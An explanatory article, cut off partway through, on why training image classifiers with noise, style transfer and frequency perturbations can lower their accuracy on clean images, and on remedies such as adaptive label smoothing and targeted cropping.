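# Why corruption-style augmentation can lower accuracy on clean images, and how the loss is reduced

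## Clean images, corrupted images and augmented training

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "frog" or "truck". Modern classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples. They tend to lose accuracy on noisy, blurred or foggy pictures when the training pictures had no such defects. A common countermeasure is to damage training pictures on purpose. This is a form of data augmentation, or training on altered copies, which *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still lists as a dominant direction in this field. The countermeasure usually works, but it often makes the network somewhat less accurate on undamaged pictures. Researchers have proposed several explanations for that loss and a range of remedies.

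### How training works

A network contains many adjustable numbers called weights. Given an image x, it outputs a probability for every class. Training uses the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y | x), where y is the true label. The loss is close to 0 when the network gives the right class a probability near 1, about 0.7 when the probability is one half, and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. An optimizer takes a batch of a few dozen to a few hundred images, averages the loss over them and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average. Training runs for tens or hundreds of epochs, each of which is one pass through the whole training set. Researchers then measure accuracy on test images that the optimizer never used. Clean accuracy is the share of undamaged test images that the network classifies correctly.

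Most of the evidence comes from three datasets. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes CIFAR-10 as 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in 10 classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. The most widely used subset of ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes, and researchers commonly use the validation images as the test set.

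Augmentation replaces an image, each time it is used in training, with a randomly altered copy that keeps the same label. The mildest forms mirror the image or shift it by a few pixels. A mirrored frog is still a frog, so the network sees more variety without anyone labelling more images. In Krizhevsky's early baseline, augmentation cut the test error on CIFAR-10 from 18% to 11%. Augmentation therefore does not lower clean accuracy in general, though particular kinds of alteration can.

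### Noise, painted textures and gratings

Corruption-style augmentation is training on copies of images altered by noise, style transfer or changes to their spatial frequencies, with the label kept.

Gaussian noise is the simplest case. Take an image whose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), add an independent random number to every value, and clip whatever falls outside the range:

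x′ = clip(x + n, 0, 1), with each entry of n drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

At σ = 0.1, a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 ends up between 0.4 and 0.6 about two-thirds of the time, and the image looks as grainy as a photograph taken in poor light. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) drew a new σ at every training step, uniformly between 0 and a maximum of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 or 0.4 on ImageNet. Some batches were therefore almost clean, which matters when comparing these σ values with those from a study that keeps σ fixed.

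Style transfer keeps the shapes in a picture and repaints the surfaces. The usual method, adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN), works on the internal features of a pretrained network. An encoder turns a photograph into a stack of feature maps c and a painting into a stack s. AdaIN then shifts and rescales each map of the photograph until its mean and standard deviation match the painting's:

AdaIN(c, s) = std(s) · (c − mean(c)) / std(c) + mean(s)

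A decoder turns the result back into an image. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, blend the stylized features with the original ones in the proportion α to 1 − α, so that α = 1 gives full stylization and α = 0 only reconstructs the photograph. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used α = 1 to give every ImageNet picture the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A ring-tailed lemur, for example, keeps its outline, but brushwork replaces the texture of its fur. After training on ordinary images, ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, had the right class among its five best guesses for 92.9% of ordinary validation images but only 16.4% of stylized ones.

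Frequency perturbations rest on the fact that any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients of light (low frequencies) to fine stripes (high frequencies). A Fourier basis pattern is a single such wave. Yin and colleagues write U(i, j) for the pattern at frequency coordinates (i, j), scaled so that its squared pixel values sum to 1, and perturb each colour channel separately:

x′ = x + r · v · U(i, j)

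Here r is a random sign, +1 or −1, and v is the strength. On a 32 × 32 image, v = 4 adds stripes that raise and lower the brightness by up to roughly 0.18. Yin and colleagues used these patterns to test which frequencies cause a trained network to make errors. *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap* (Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio, 2024) turned the idea into a training method. The method adds a different wave, of random frequency and direction, to each of the red, green and blue channels and clips the sum to [0, 1]. It draws the strength from an exponential distribution, so strong waves are rare.

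These random alterations do not depend on the network being trained. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is a small change to an image that an attacker optimizes to make a particular network misclassify it. Adversarial training generates such perturbations throughout training and teaches the network to classify the perturbed images correctly.

### The corruption benchmarks

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test of how well classifiers perform on corrupted images. Its main dataset, ImageNet-C, consists of ImageNet validation images altered by 15 types of synthetic corruption, each at 5 severities. The types cover noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital effects such as low contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are the equivalents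 for the smaller CIFAR datasets. The benchmark measures average performance over these corruptions, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst case among small changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) reports experiments that follow this approach, using clean datasets for training and validation and corruptions only at test time.

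Their summary score is the mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption type, one adds up the network's error rates over the severities and divides by the same sum for a reference network. The mCE is the average of these ratios, and lower is better.

Because mCE divides a network's error on each corruption by a reference network's error, it gives great weight to corruptions that the reference already handles well. Suppose the reference network errs on 40% and 60% of noisy images at two severities, and on 10% and 20% of foggy ones. A new network errs on 10% and 30% of the noisy images and on 18% and 30% of the foggy ones. Its corruption error is (10 + 30) / (40 + 60) = 0.4 for noise and (18 + 30) / (10 + 20) = 1.6 for fog, so its mCE is (0.4 + 1.6) / 2 = 1.0. By this score the new network is no better than the reference, although its average error is 22%, compared with 32.5% for the reference.

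The choice of reference also differs between papers. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, an older and weaker network, while Yin and colleagues divide by those of the same architecture trained without the augmentation. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) reports both kinds of score. Its noise-trained ResNet-50 has an mCE of 0.739 on the released ImageNet-C files with AlexNet as the reference. With the plain ResNet-50 as the reference, the mCE is 0.898, but this score covers only 12 of the corruptions and omits the JPEG compression that the released files add to every image. Comparing mCEs from different papers may therefore be meaningless.

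A good score can also come from training images that happen to resemble the test corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, note that overlaying several shifted copies of a picture produces something like motion blur, and that networks trained on such images do well on motion blur without having trained on it. They found that gains shrank markedly on new corruptions chosen to look unlike the old ones. To guard against this, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues also compute the score without the noise corruptions. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with Gaussian noise, the mCE then rises from 0.887 to 0.995, so nearly all of the network's advantage came from resisting noise.

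### The clean-accuracy cost

However one computes it, mCE leaves clean images out. The quantity of interest needs its own definition:

clean-accuracy cost = clean accuracy without the augmentation − clean accuracy with it

Both accuracies are measured with the same architecture on the same undamaged test images, and the loss in accuracy is the difference between them in percentage points. A negative loss means that accuracy rose with augmented training.

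A "trade-off between robustness and accuracy" may mean this loss of clean accuracy or one of two other losses. The CIFAR-10 results of Yin and colleagues include all three.

| | Plain training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 96.26% | 93.69% | 87.25% |
| Accuracy on shot noise | 67.73% | 92.33% | 82.75% |
| Accuracy on contrast changes | 82.25% | 57.03% | 77.00% |
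| Accuracy on fog | 89.97% | 71.94% | 72.63% |
| Average over 15 corruptions | 77.28% | 82.92% | 80.95% |
| mCE (plain network = 1) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.08 |

Noise training lowered clean accuracy by 2.57 points in this experiment, from 96.26 to 93.69. It also lowered accuracy by 18 points on fog and 25 points on contrast changes. These are losses of robustness to other corruptions, and a remedy that eliminated the clean-accuracy loss could leave them unchanged. They also explain why the mCE barely changed while average accuracy under corruption rose by more than 5 points, as in the toy case.

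The 9-point drop in the last column comes from adversarial perturbations and is more than three times the drop from noise. Mintun and colleagues say that work on corruption robustness often slightly improves ordinary test error, while adversarial training harms it. Plain Gaussian noise is a counterexample in the table, but whether clean accuracy rises or falls does depend on the method.

Some robustness scores can rise when clean accuracy falls. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, for instance, define robustness to noise as accuracy on noisy images minus accuracy on clean ones, so a network can score higher just by getting worse at clean images. This is one reason they also require a minimum clean accuracy when choosing their settings.

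### Conditions of a fair comparison

The subtraction isolates the effect of the augmentation only if the two networks differ in nothing else. Ordinary augmentation is the most obvious thing to match. It changed the result of Krizhevsky's baseline by 7 points, far more than the 2.57 points above, so comparison with a network trained without flips and crops could make almost any method look harmless. Yin and colleagues and Gontijo Lopes and colleagues used flips and crops for all their networks, including the baselines. Other training choices, such as label smoothing, also matter. Label smoothing softens the target so that the right class gets slightly less than full probability. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues found that it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.4% to 76.7% with no augmentation beyond flips and crops.

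Training length is hard to equalize. If altered copies replace the originals, equal epochs mean equal numbers of weight updates, but if the copies are added to the originals, the augmented network gets more updates per epoch. Harder training images may also need a longer schedule before they improve clean accuracy, so a drop in clean accuracy measured on a short schedule may partly reflect unfinished learning. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues give the example of Dropblock, a method that blanks out regions of a network's features. They saw no clean gains at 90 epochs, whereas earlier work had found gains after 270. However, they add that training for 270 epochs did not change their analysis.

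The effect on clean accuracy also depends on whether the network starts from random weights or an already trained model, and on which images it trains on last. Geirhos and colleagues report 76.13% clean accuracy for a plain ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 74.59% after joint training on ordinary and stylized images, a drop of 1.54 points. When they then continued training on ordinary images alone, accuracy rose to 76.72%, 0.59 points above the plain network. But the plain network did not get this extra training, so the comparison does not separate the effect of stylized images from that of further training.

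How much clean accuracy an augmentation loses depends on its strength, which researchers choose according to their goals. Among the settings they tried, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues kept the most robust network whose clean accuracy stayed above a fixed minimum. With that rule, a much deeper network, ResNet-200, reached 78.7% with Gaussian noise against 78.6% without, a gain of 0.1 points. At a higher noise setting it reached 78.1%, a loss of 0.5 points. A study that tuned for robustness alone would have reported 78.1%, and one that tuned for clean accuracy would have reported 78.7%.

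Differences of this size can be partly due to chance. The random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, determines a network's initial weights and the order of its training images, so two networks that differ only in their seed end with different accuracies. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained one small network 500 times on CIFAR-10 and found that results near 90.5% were as common as results near 91.0%. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives Picard's figures as a standard deviation of 0.1 points and a gap of 0.5 points between the best and worst of 50 seeds. If ResNet-200 varies about as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.14 points. The 0.5-point loss is then probably real, but the 0.1-point gain is too small to distinguish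 from chance.

Picking the best seed does not make the comparison more reliable. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found CIFAR-10 runs with accuracy above 95% where the average was 94.42%, but seeds that did well on one half of the test images did no better than average on the other half. The sound procedure is to average over several seeds for both networks, though even that may not show whether a small effect is real. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, trained 20 networks per setting on CIFAR-10 and measured 91.93% accuracy with very weak uniform noise and 91.68% without it. This gain of 0.25 percentage points was not significant at the 95% confidence level.

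## How large the cost is and when it becomes a gain

The same augmentation can lower clean accuracy on one dataset and raise it on another. Yoo and Yoon show this in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, where they trained networks with five augmentation methods on four datasets and compared each with a network trained without that method.

AugMix blends several altered copies of a picture with the original. RandAugment applies random operations from a fixed list, including rotations, shifts and colour changes. PixMix blends the picture with others, such as fractals. DeepAugment passes the picture through an image-to-image network whose internal computations are randomly altered, and StyleAug repaints it in a random style. StyleAug is the closest to corruption-style augmentation as defined above. AugMix and RandAugment also move and rotate the picture's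 contents, which affects how their results can be interpreted.

On CIFAR, Yoo and Yoon trained a WideResNet-40-2 (40 layers, twice the standard width) for 200 epochs and averaged three runs. On ImageNet and tinyImageNet, they trained a ResNet-18, a smaller network from the same family as ResNet-50, for 50 epochs. TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images from 200 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points, so a minus sign means accuracy fell.

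| | Plain accuracy | AugMix | RandAugment | PixMix | DeepAugment | StyleAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.48% | −0.15 | −0.63 | −2.62 | −4.43 | −15.13 |
| tinyImageNet | 64.74% | +0.34 | +5.35 | +2.23 | +4.76 | −14.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.25% | +5.35 | +5.52 | +5.50 | −9.33 | +0.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.82% | +5.58 | +9.38 | +9.86 | −15.57 | −26.06 |

Every method lowered accuracy on ImageNet. Yoo and Yoon ran that experiment only once, and if ResNet-18 varies between seeds about as much as ResNet-50, chance could easily produce AugMix's 0.15-point loss, though not the larger losses. They also trained for only fifty epochs, which probably put the harsher methods at a disadvantage.

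On ImageNet, AugMix lost very little clean accuracy, but it lowered the average error on corrupted images by only 0.03 points, from 69.37%. PixMix lowered that error by 7.86 points and lost 2.62 points of clean accuracy, while DeepAugment lowered it by 12.69 points and lost 4.43. Both therefore lost about one point of clean accuracy for every three points gained on corrupted images. StyleAug did worse on both clean and corrupted images.

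Yoo and Yoon explain the differences between methods by how many altered copies stay very close to the original image. They theorize that such copies steer training towards flat minima, which are weight settings where small changes barely raise the loss, and that networks at flat minima do better on new data. The CIFAR-100 results fit this theory, since DeepAugment and StyleAug produced no close copies and lost a lot of clean accuracy. The pattern does not hold for clean accuracy on ImageNet, where AugMix and DeepAugment placed almost the same share of copies close to the original (1.13% and 1.10% within a distance of 40), yet DeepAugment lost nearly thirty times as much. Yoo and Yoon also note that robustness and clean accuracy correlate only weakly in their results.

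### The CIFAR gains and their baselines

Gains of more than 5 points on CIFAR-10 are surprisingly large, and the plain network reaches a surprisingly low 90.25%. Yoo and Yoon say that they followed the AugMix training procedure with twice as many epochs, but not whether they trained the plain network with flips and crops.

Other results suggest that Yoo and Yoon's plain network was trained with neither flips nor crops. In *Affinity and Diversity*, Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020) trained a somewhat smaller network, WideResNet-28-2, without flips or crops and reached 89.7%. In *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a wider network, WideResNet-28-4, with flips alone and reached 93.92% on CIFAR-10 and 73.87% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figure is 9 points above that of Yoo and Yoon's plain network.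 Network width may explain some of that gap, but hardly all of it.

The comparison is unfair if only the augmented networks were trained with flips and crops. If none of the networks were, the comparison is fair, but flips and crops would have produced much of the gain anyway, because AugMix and RandAugment shift images much as a random crop does.

The results of Siedel and colleagues let us estimate what remains. They tested TrivialAugment with and without random crops. This method is similar to RandAugment and applies one random operation at a random strength to each image. All their networks were trained with flips, and each figure is a mean over five runs.

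| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips only | 93.92% | 73.87% | 58.83% |
| Flips and TrivialAugment | 96.42% | 80.41% | 65.35% |
| Flips and crops | 95.09% | 76.58% | 60.62% |
| Flips, crops and TrivialAugment | 96.64% | 80.20% | 65.44% |

Without crops, TrivialAugment added 2.50 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.54 on CIFAR-100. When both the baseline and TrivialAugment runs used crops, it added 1.55 and 3.62. The gains on small datasets are real, but leaving out crops made them look 60 to 80% larger. It would be a mistake to quote Yoo and Yoon's 5 points as the gain from adding AugMix or PixMix to a normal CIFAR-10 training run.

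### More variety, but a shifted distribution

Augmentation can both raise and lower clean accuracy. The gain comes from more varied training data, which makes it harder for the network to memorize individual images. This makes augmentation a form of regularization, a general name for techniques that reduce error on new data without necessarily reducing it on the training data. Hernández-García and König (2019), in *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks*, compared augmentation with two other regularizers, weight decay and dropout. Networks trained with augmentation alone adapted more easily to changes in architecture or dataset size, whereas weight decay and dropout needed retuning.

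The opposing effect is that augmentation shifts the training data away from the clean test images, so part of the network's training goes to pictures unlike any in the test. In an extreme case, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues turned every CIFAR-10 training image upside down. This added no variety, since each picture always looked the same, and it lowered test accuracy by almost 50%.

The same researchers separated the two effects by altering every training image once and keeping the altered set fixed, instead of drawing a new alteration each time an image came up. The network therefore saw exactly as many different pictures as in plain training. Without the extra variety, almost every augmentation gave lower accuracy than plain training. A few versions of cropping gave a gain, but it was smaller than the standard error.

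To measure the two effects, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues defined two quantities. Affinity measures the shift. Train a network m on clean images, then test it on clean validation images D and on altered copies D′ of the same images:

affinity = accuracy(m, D′) − accuracy(m, D)

If a network classifies 90% of clean images correctly but only 75% of rotated ones, rotation has an affinity of −15 points for that network. An affinity of 0 means the alteration doesn't change the network's accuracy. Affinity is designed to depend on the network as well as the images. In a toy problem with two clusters of points, it changed only when the data moved relative to the boundary between the classes, whereas a standard statistical distance also changed when the data moved in ways that were irrelevant to the classification.

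Diversity is the average training loss at the end of training with the augmentation. The reasoning is that more varied data are harder to fit, so a higher final loss indicates more variety.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured the affinity and diversity of 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet. Neither predicted test accuracy by itself. At similar diversity, augmentations with higher affinity did better, and at similar affinity, more diversity generally helped. Some very disruptive augmentations were still useful. Rotating half the images by 45° had an affinity below −15 points but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by more than 2 points.

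Neither affinity nor diversity is enough by itself to judge an augmentation. Leaving the images untouched gives a perfect affinity of 0 but no benefit. Replacing every image with random static would give a very high training loss, and therefore high diversity, but the network would learn nothing. Measuring diversity also requires a full training run with the augmentation, after which one could measure test accuracy directly, so the pair is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them. The study gives no formula for how much diversity makes up for a given loss of affinity.

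Affinity is the same measure that is usually used for a network's robustness to an alteration. The alterations a plain network most needs training against are therefore those with low affinity, which are also the most likely to lower clean accuracy unless the added variety makes up for it. Stylization, which repaints images, is a clear example. The scores that Geirhos and colleagues reported for a plain ResNet-50 give it an affinity of −76.5 points in top-5 accuracy.

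### Images that lose their class

Both effects described so far apply when the altered image still matches its label. But a strong alteration can remove the features that identify the image's class, and the network then trains on a wrong label.

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, put this into a short theorem. Let f\*(x) be the true label of an image x, y the label in the training set, T(x) a randomly altered copy, and f the trained network. Suppose that

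Σ E‖y − f\*(T(x))‖² > 0 and Σ E‖y − f(T(x))‖² = 0,

where the sums run over the training images and E averages over the random alterations. The left-hand condition holds when some altered copies no longer deserve their label. The right-hand condition holds when the network has fitted all its training labels perfectly, wrong ones included. The network must then differ from the true function, and more training on the same data cannot correct it.

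The theorem is correct, but its use is limited. Networks trained with strong augmentation rarely fit their training data perfectly, and the diversity measure reflects this high final loss. More importantly, the theorem guarantees errors on altered images, which lower clean accuracy only if those images look like clean images of something else.

Whether an altered image can still be recognised also depends on its class. Balestriero and colleagues tested six pretrained ImageNet networks on random crops of decreasing size. Averaged over classes, accuracy held up until less than about 30% of the picture remained, but some classes needed only 8%, while others began to lose accuracy at around 50%. The test in effect measures affinity class by class, so it cannot fully distinguish crops that no longer contain enough information to identify the class from crops that are merely unfamiliar to the networks.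 However, the six networks agreed on which classes were fragile, which makes lost class information the more likely explanation.

### Losses that the average hides

If augmentation damages the labels of some classes more than others, average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some classes falls. Most of the evidence concerns random resized cropping, which cuts out part of a picture and enlarges it. This is ordinary rather than corruption-style augmentation, but the same mechanism should apply to both.

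As Balestriero and colleagues allowed smaller crops, down to 8% of the image, the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet rose, but its accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown". In a test at 99% confidence, 26 of the 1,000 classes (2.6%) got worse. Chance would produce about ten at most, on average, so the 26 are unlikely to be all noise. The effect was weaker in newer architectures, with 0.7% of classes getting worse for a vision transformer and none for ConvNeXt-Tiny.

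Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, suspected that ImageNet's labels explained part of the measured loss. Each validation image has one official label, though many show several objects, and some classes are near-duplicates ("sunglass" and "sunglasses"). They rescored the networks with a later set of human-checked labels that accepts any plausible answer. For the 50 classes that strong cropping hurt most, the average drop shrank from 5 points to 1. Accuracy on "barn spider", the earlier study's main example, was highest under the strongest cropping.

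Something remains after this correction. Under the better labels 37 classes still lost more than 4 points, compared with 83 under the official ones. (Both counts are somewhat generous, because they compare the strongest cropping with whichever strength suited each class best.) Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions behind the worst drops:

| Kind of confusion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
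| Similar but distinct classes | 53% | frying pan and wok |
| Objects that often appear together | 21% | academic gown and mortarboard |
| Practically identical classes | 16% | sunglass and sunglasses |
| Unrelated classes | 10% | bath towel and pillow |

Their explanation adds the link missing from the theorem. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but still be labelled "car". The network then learns to predict "car" for images of wheels, which lowers its accuracy on clean images of the class "wheel". Accuracy therefore falls in a different class from the one whose images the augmentation spoiled.

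If this explanation is right, weakening the cropping for the classes that attract the false answers, such as "car", should help the harmed classes. Balestriero and colleagues had instead tried to stop cropping the harmed classes, which failed. When Kirichenko and colleagues repeated this, accuracy on the 50 worst classes dropped from 53.93% to 43.02%. They then weakened the cropping for 50 of the classes that attracted the false answers. This raised accuracy on the harmed classes to 56.34%, while the overall average slipped only from 76.79% to 76.68%. Mild cropping for every class gave 59.11% on the harmed classes but lowered the overall average by more than 2 points. The targeted change thus recovered a bit under half of the loss with almost no drop in overall accuracy, which is decent evidence for the explanation.

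*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) examines the range of accuracies across classes and proposes a training method that limits how much augmentation widens it.

For alterations closer to corruption, Kirichenko and colleagues report that RandAugment at its standard strength raised a vision transformer's average accuracy on ImageNet by about 0.5 points but lowered accuracy on a minority of classes by about 4 points. The classes that models confused after training with RandAugment or colour changes often differed in colour or texture. This is consistent with label damage, since these alterations disturb the features that tell such classes apart. Label damage may also partly explain why StyleAug gained 0.34 points on CIFAR-10 but lost 26 points on the finer classes of CIFAR-100, although nobody has tested this directly.

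### Softer labels for stronger alterations

If wrong labels cause part of the cost, one remedy is to make the labels less certain. Adaptive label smoothing lowers the target probability of the correct class as the alteration gets stronger and spreads the remainder over the other classes. One version that Siedel and colleagues used sets

target probability = 1 − φᵏ(1 − p),

where φ is the strength of the alteration on a scale from 0 to 1, p is the lowest probability allowed, and k controls the shape of the curve. With k = 2 and p = 0.3, the values they used for noise, a half-strength alteration gets a target of 0.825 and a full-strength one gets 0.3. They chose p to match how often people recognize noisy pictures.

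Softer labels worked best with random crops, where they raised clean accuracy from 95.09% to 95.99% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.58% to 78.01% on CIFAR-100. However, accuracy on corrupted images fell by 1.5 and 2.6 points, respectively. With Gaussian noise over the whole image, softer labels recovered only 0.18 of the 2.26 points lost on CIFAR-10 and none of the loss on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet.

The experiment was too weak to rule out label damage as a reason noise lowers accuracy. Siedel and colleagues define φ for noise as the product of the standard deviation, a random factor of at most 1, and the share of the image covered. If their setting of 0.1 is a standard deviation, φ never exceeds 0.1 and the target probability never drops below 0.993, so the "soft" labels were practically hard. For much stronger noise confined to a square patch, the same formula lowers the target probability to about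 0.74. These softer labels raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.32% to 94.84% but gave no gain on the other two datasets.

Siedel and colleagues found that softening the labels helped with individual operations, but the benefit disappeared as they added more of them. With TrivialAugment's mixture of alterations, softening didn't improve accuracy by more than the variation between runs, and more aggressive softening mostly lowered it. With ordinary hard labels, TrivialAugment still improves clean accuracy by several points, even though it distorts some images beyond recognition. Training can apparently tolerate a fair amount of label damage when the alterations are varied enough.

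### What decides the sign

Dataset size is probably the most important factor. A network can memorize much of a training set of 50,000 or 100,000 pictures, so extra variety helps a lot. A ResNet-18 that makes 50 passes over 1.28 million images has little opportunity to memorize them, so the shift in the data matters more. This fits the contrast between ImageNet and the smaller datasets. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also mention that augmentation tended to have larger effects when they cut CIFAR-10 to between 1,024 and 16,384 images, though they do not show those results. Comparing gains in percentage points can be misleading. TrivialAugment gained 6.54 points on CIFAR-100 and only 2.50 on CIFAR-10, but it removed 25% of the errors on CIFAR-100 and 41% on CIFAR-10.

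There is less evidence on the effect of image resolution. DeepAugment raised clean accuracy by 4.76 points on tinyImageNet and lowered it by 4.43 on ImageNet with the same architecture and number of epochs, but the two datasets also differ in size and number of classes. On CIFAR's 32 × 32 images, it lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 points, so smaller images do not consistently lead to gains. A small image has less detail, so a distortion that leaves a large photograph recognizable may make a small one unrecognizable. Isolating the effect of resolution would require an experiment that varies only resolution.

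The effect of augmentation strength is more predictable. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues raised the share of CIFAR-10 images rotated by 60° from 10% to 90%, affinity fell steadily, but accuracy rose and then fell. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar pattern with RandAugment, which improved their vision transformer's accuracy up to the standard setting and lowered it markedly beyond that. The transformer's gain also shows that RandAugment does not always reduce accuracy on ImageNet, although it lowered the accuracy of Yoo and Yoon's ResNet-18 by 0.63 points.

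A stronger baseline shrinks gains, as the comparison with and without crops showed, but it can also shrink drops in clean accuracy. In Siedel and colleagues' experiments, Gaussian noise lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.26 points when added to flips alone and by 0.90 points when added to flips and TrivialAugment. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding drops were 5.02 and 3.11 points.

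## Image information that augmented training discards

People can still recognize a CIFAR-10 picture with moderate Gaussian noise on it, so spoiled labels are unlikely to explain all of the accuracy that noise training loses. A common alternative explanation is that noise makes useful parts of the image unreliable and the network learns to do without them. The argument runs as follows:

1. On clean images, fine detail and texture help to predict the class.
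2. The augmentation scrambles them, so they predict the class less well on augmented images.
3. Training therefore gives them less weight.
4. On clean images, where they are still informative, the network makes more errors.

The first two steps are easy to believe, but the third depends on the unstated assumption that the network weights fine detail equally in clean and noisy images.

### A worked example with two features

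Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an image consists of two numbers:

shape = y + n₁ and texture = y + n₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are independent normal noise with variance 1. A classifier computes shape + w · texture and predicts the sign of the result. If the noise in the texture feature has variance v, its accuracy is

Φ((1 + w) / √(1 + w²v)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is highest at w = 1/v. On clean data v = 1, so the two features deserve equal weight. Now let the augmentation add noise of variance 9 to the texture feature. Then v = 10, and the best weight on texture falls from 1 to 0.1.

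| Weight on texture | Accuracy on clean data | Accuracy on noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best for clean data) | 92.1% | 72.7% |
| 0.1 (best for noisy data) | 86.3% | 85.3% |
| 0 (texture ignored) | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Training on noisy data raises accuracy on noisy data by 12.6 points and lowers accuracy on clean data by 5.8 points. The loss occurs because the model must use one fixed weight for both kinds of data. Label damage and a shortage of examples can't explain it, since every label is correct and the amount of data is unlimited.

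A classifier that can tell noisy inputs from clean ones does not have this problem. It can use a weight of 1 on clean inputs and 0.1 on noisy ones, which gives 92.1% accuracy on clean inputs and 85.3% on noisy ones, with no loss of clean accuracy. Real images contain many clues to whether they are noisy. Grain, for example, is easy to see in a patch of sky. Whether trained networks use such clues has to be tested experimentally.

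### How much fine detail is worth

Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on images severely filtered to keep only one part of the frequency spectrum. With high-pass filtering, which keeps only fine detail, the networks exceeded 50% accuracy, although the detail was so faint that the researchers had to rescale it to make it visible in print. With low-pass filtering, which keeps only broad gradients, the images looked like simple globs of colour, and accuracy was above 30%. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%.

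Fine detail therefore predicts the class by itself. Milder filters give a better idea of how much it adds when the coarse content is also present. The "low-pass" networks in the table received every picture through a filter that removed fine detail.

| | CIFAR-10, clean | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 96.26% | 76.23% | 44.92% |
| Training with Gaussian noise | 93.69% | 74.25% | 69.56% |
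| Low-pass filter | 92.35% | 70.82% | 48.97% |

On ImageNet, this filter kept a square of 45 × 45 frequencies, about 4% of those in the usual 224 × 224 pixel input. Removing the other 96% lowered clean accuracy by only 5.4 points, so most of the class information in fine detail must also be present in the coarse content. Training with noise lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points, which is consistent with a network that still uses some fine detail.

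The last column shows that noise training does more than teach the network to filter out fine detail. It raised accuracy on noisy images by almost 25 points, compared with 4 for the filter. Gaussian noise has the same average strength at every frequency, so some of it passes through any low-pass filter, and the noise-trained network has evidently learned to classify images despite this remaining noise.

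### Which frequencies disturb a trained network

Yin and colleagues added one Fourier basis pattern at a time to test images and plotted the network's error rate at each frequency as a Fourier heat map. On CIFAR-10, a network with standard training was highly sensitive to patterns of all but the lowest frequencies. Training with noise made high-frequency patterns much less harmful and the lowest-frequency patterns slightly more harmful. Adversarial training had the same effects, and the ImageNet maps for noise training looked similar.

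A further test showed the low-frequency weakness more clearly. The researchers filtered random noise to keep only a 3 × 3 square of the lowest frequencies, rescaled it to a fixed strength, and added it to the images. The plain network's error rate on these images was less than half that of the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks.

These results are what one would expect if training had made networks rely less on fine detail and more on coarse content, but they do not prove that it did. A heat map measures how a network responds to waves added to an image. A network that had learned to filter out such waves would show equally low sensitivity to them, and it could still be using the fine detail of the image itself.

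More direct evidence comes from an experiment that suppresses fine detail inside the network and leaves the training images alone. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) added a penalty on the total variation of the first layer's outputs. For one feature map x, with positions (i, j), the total variation is

TV(x) = Σ ( |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)| + |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)| ).

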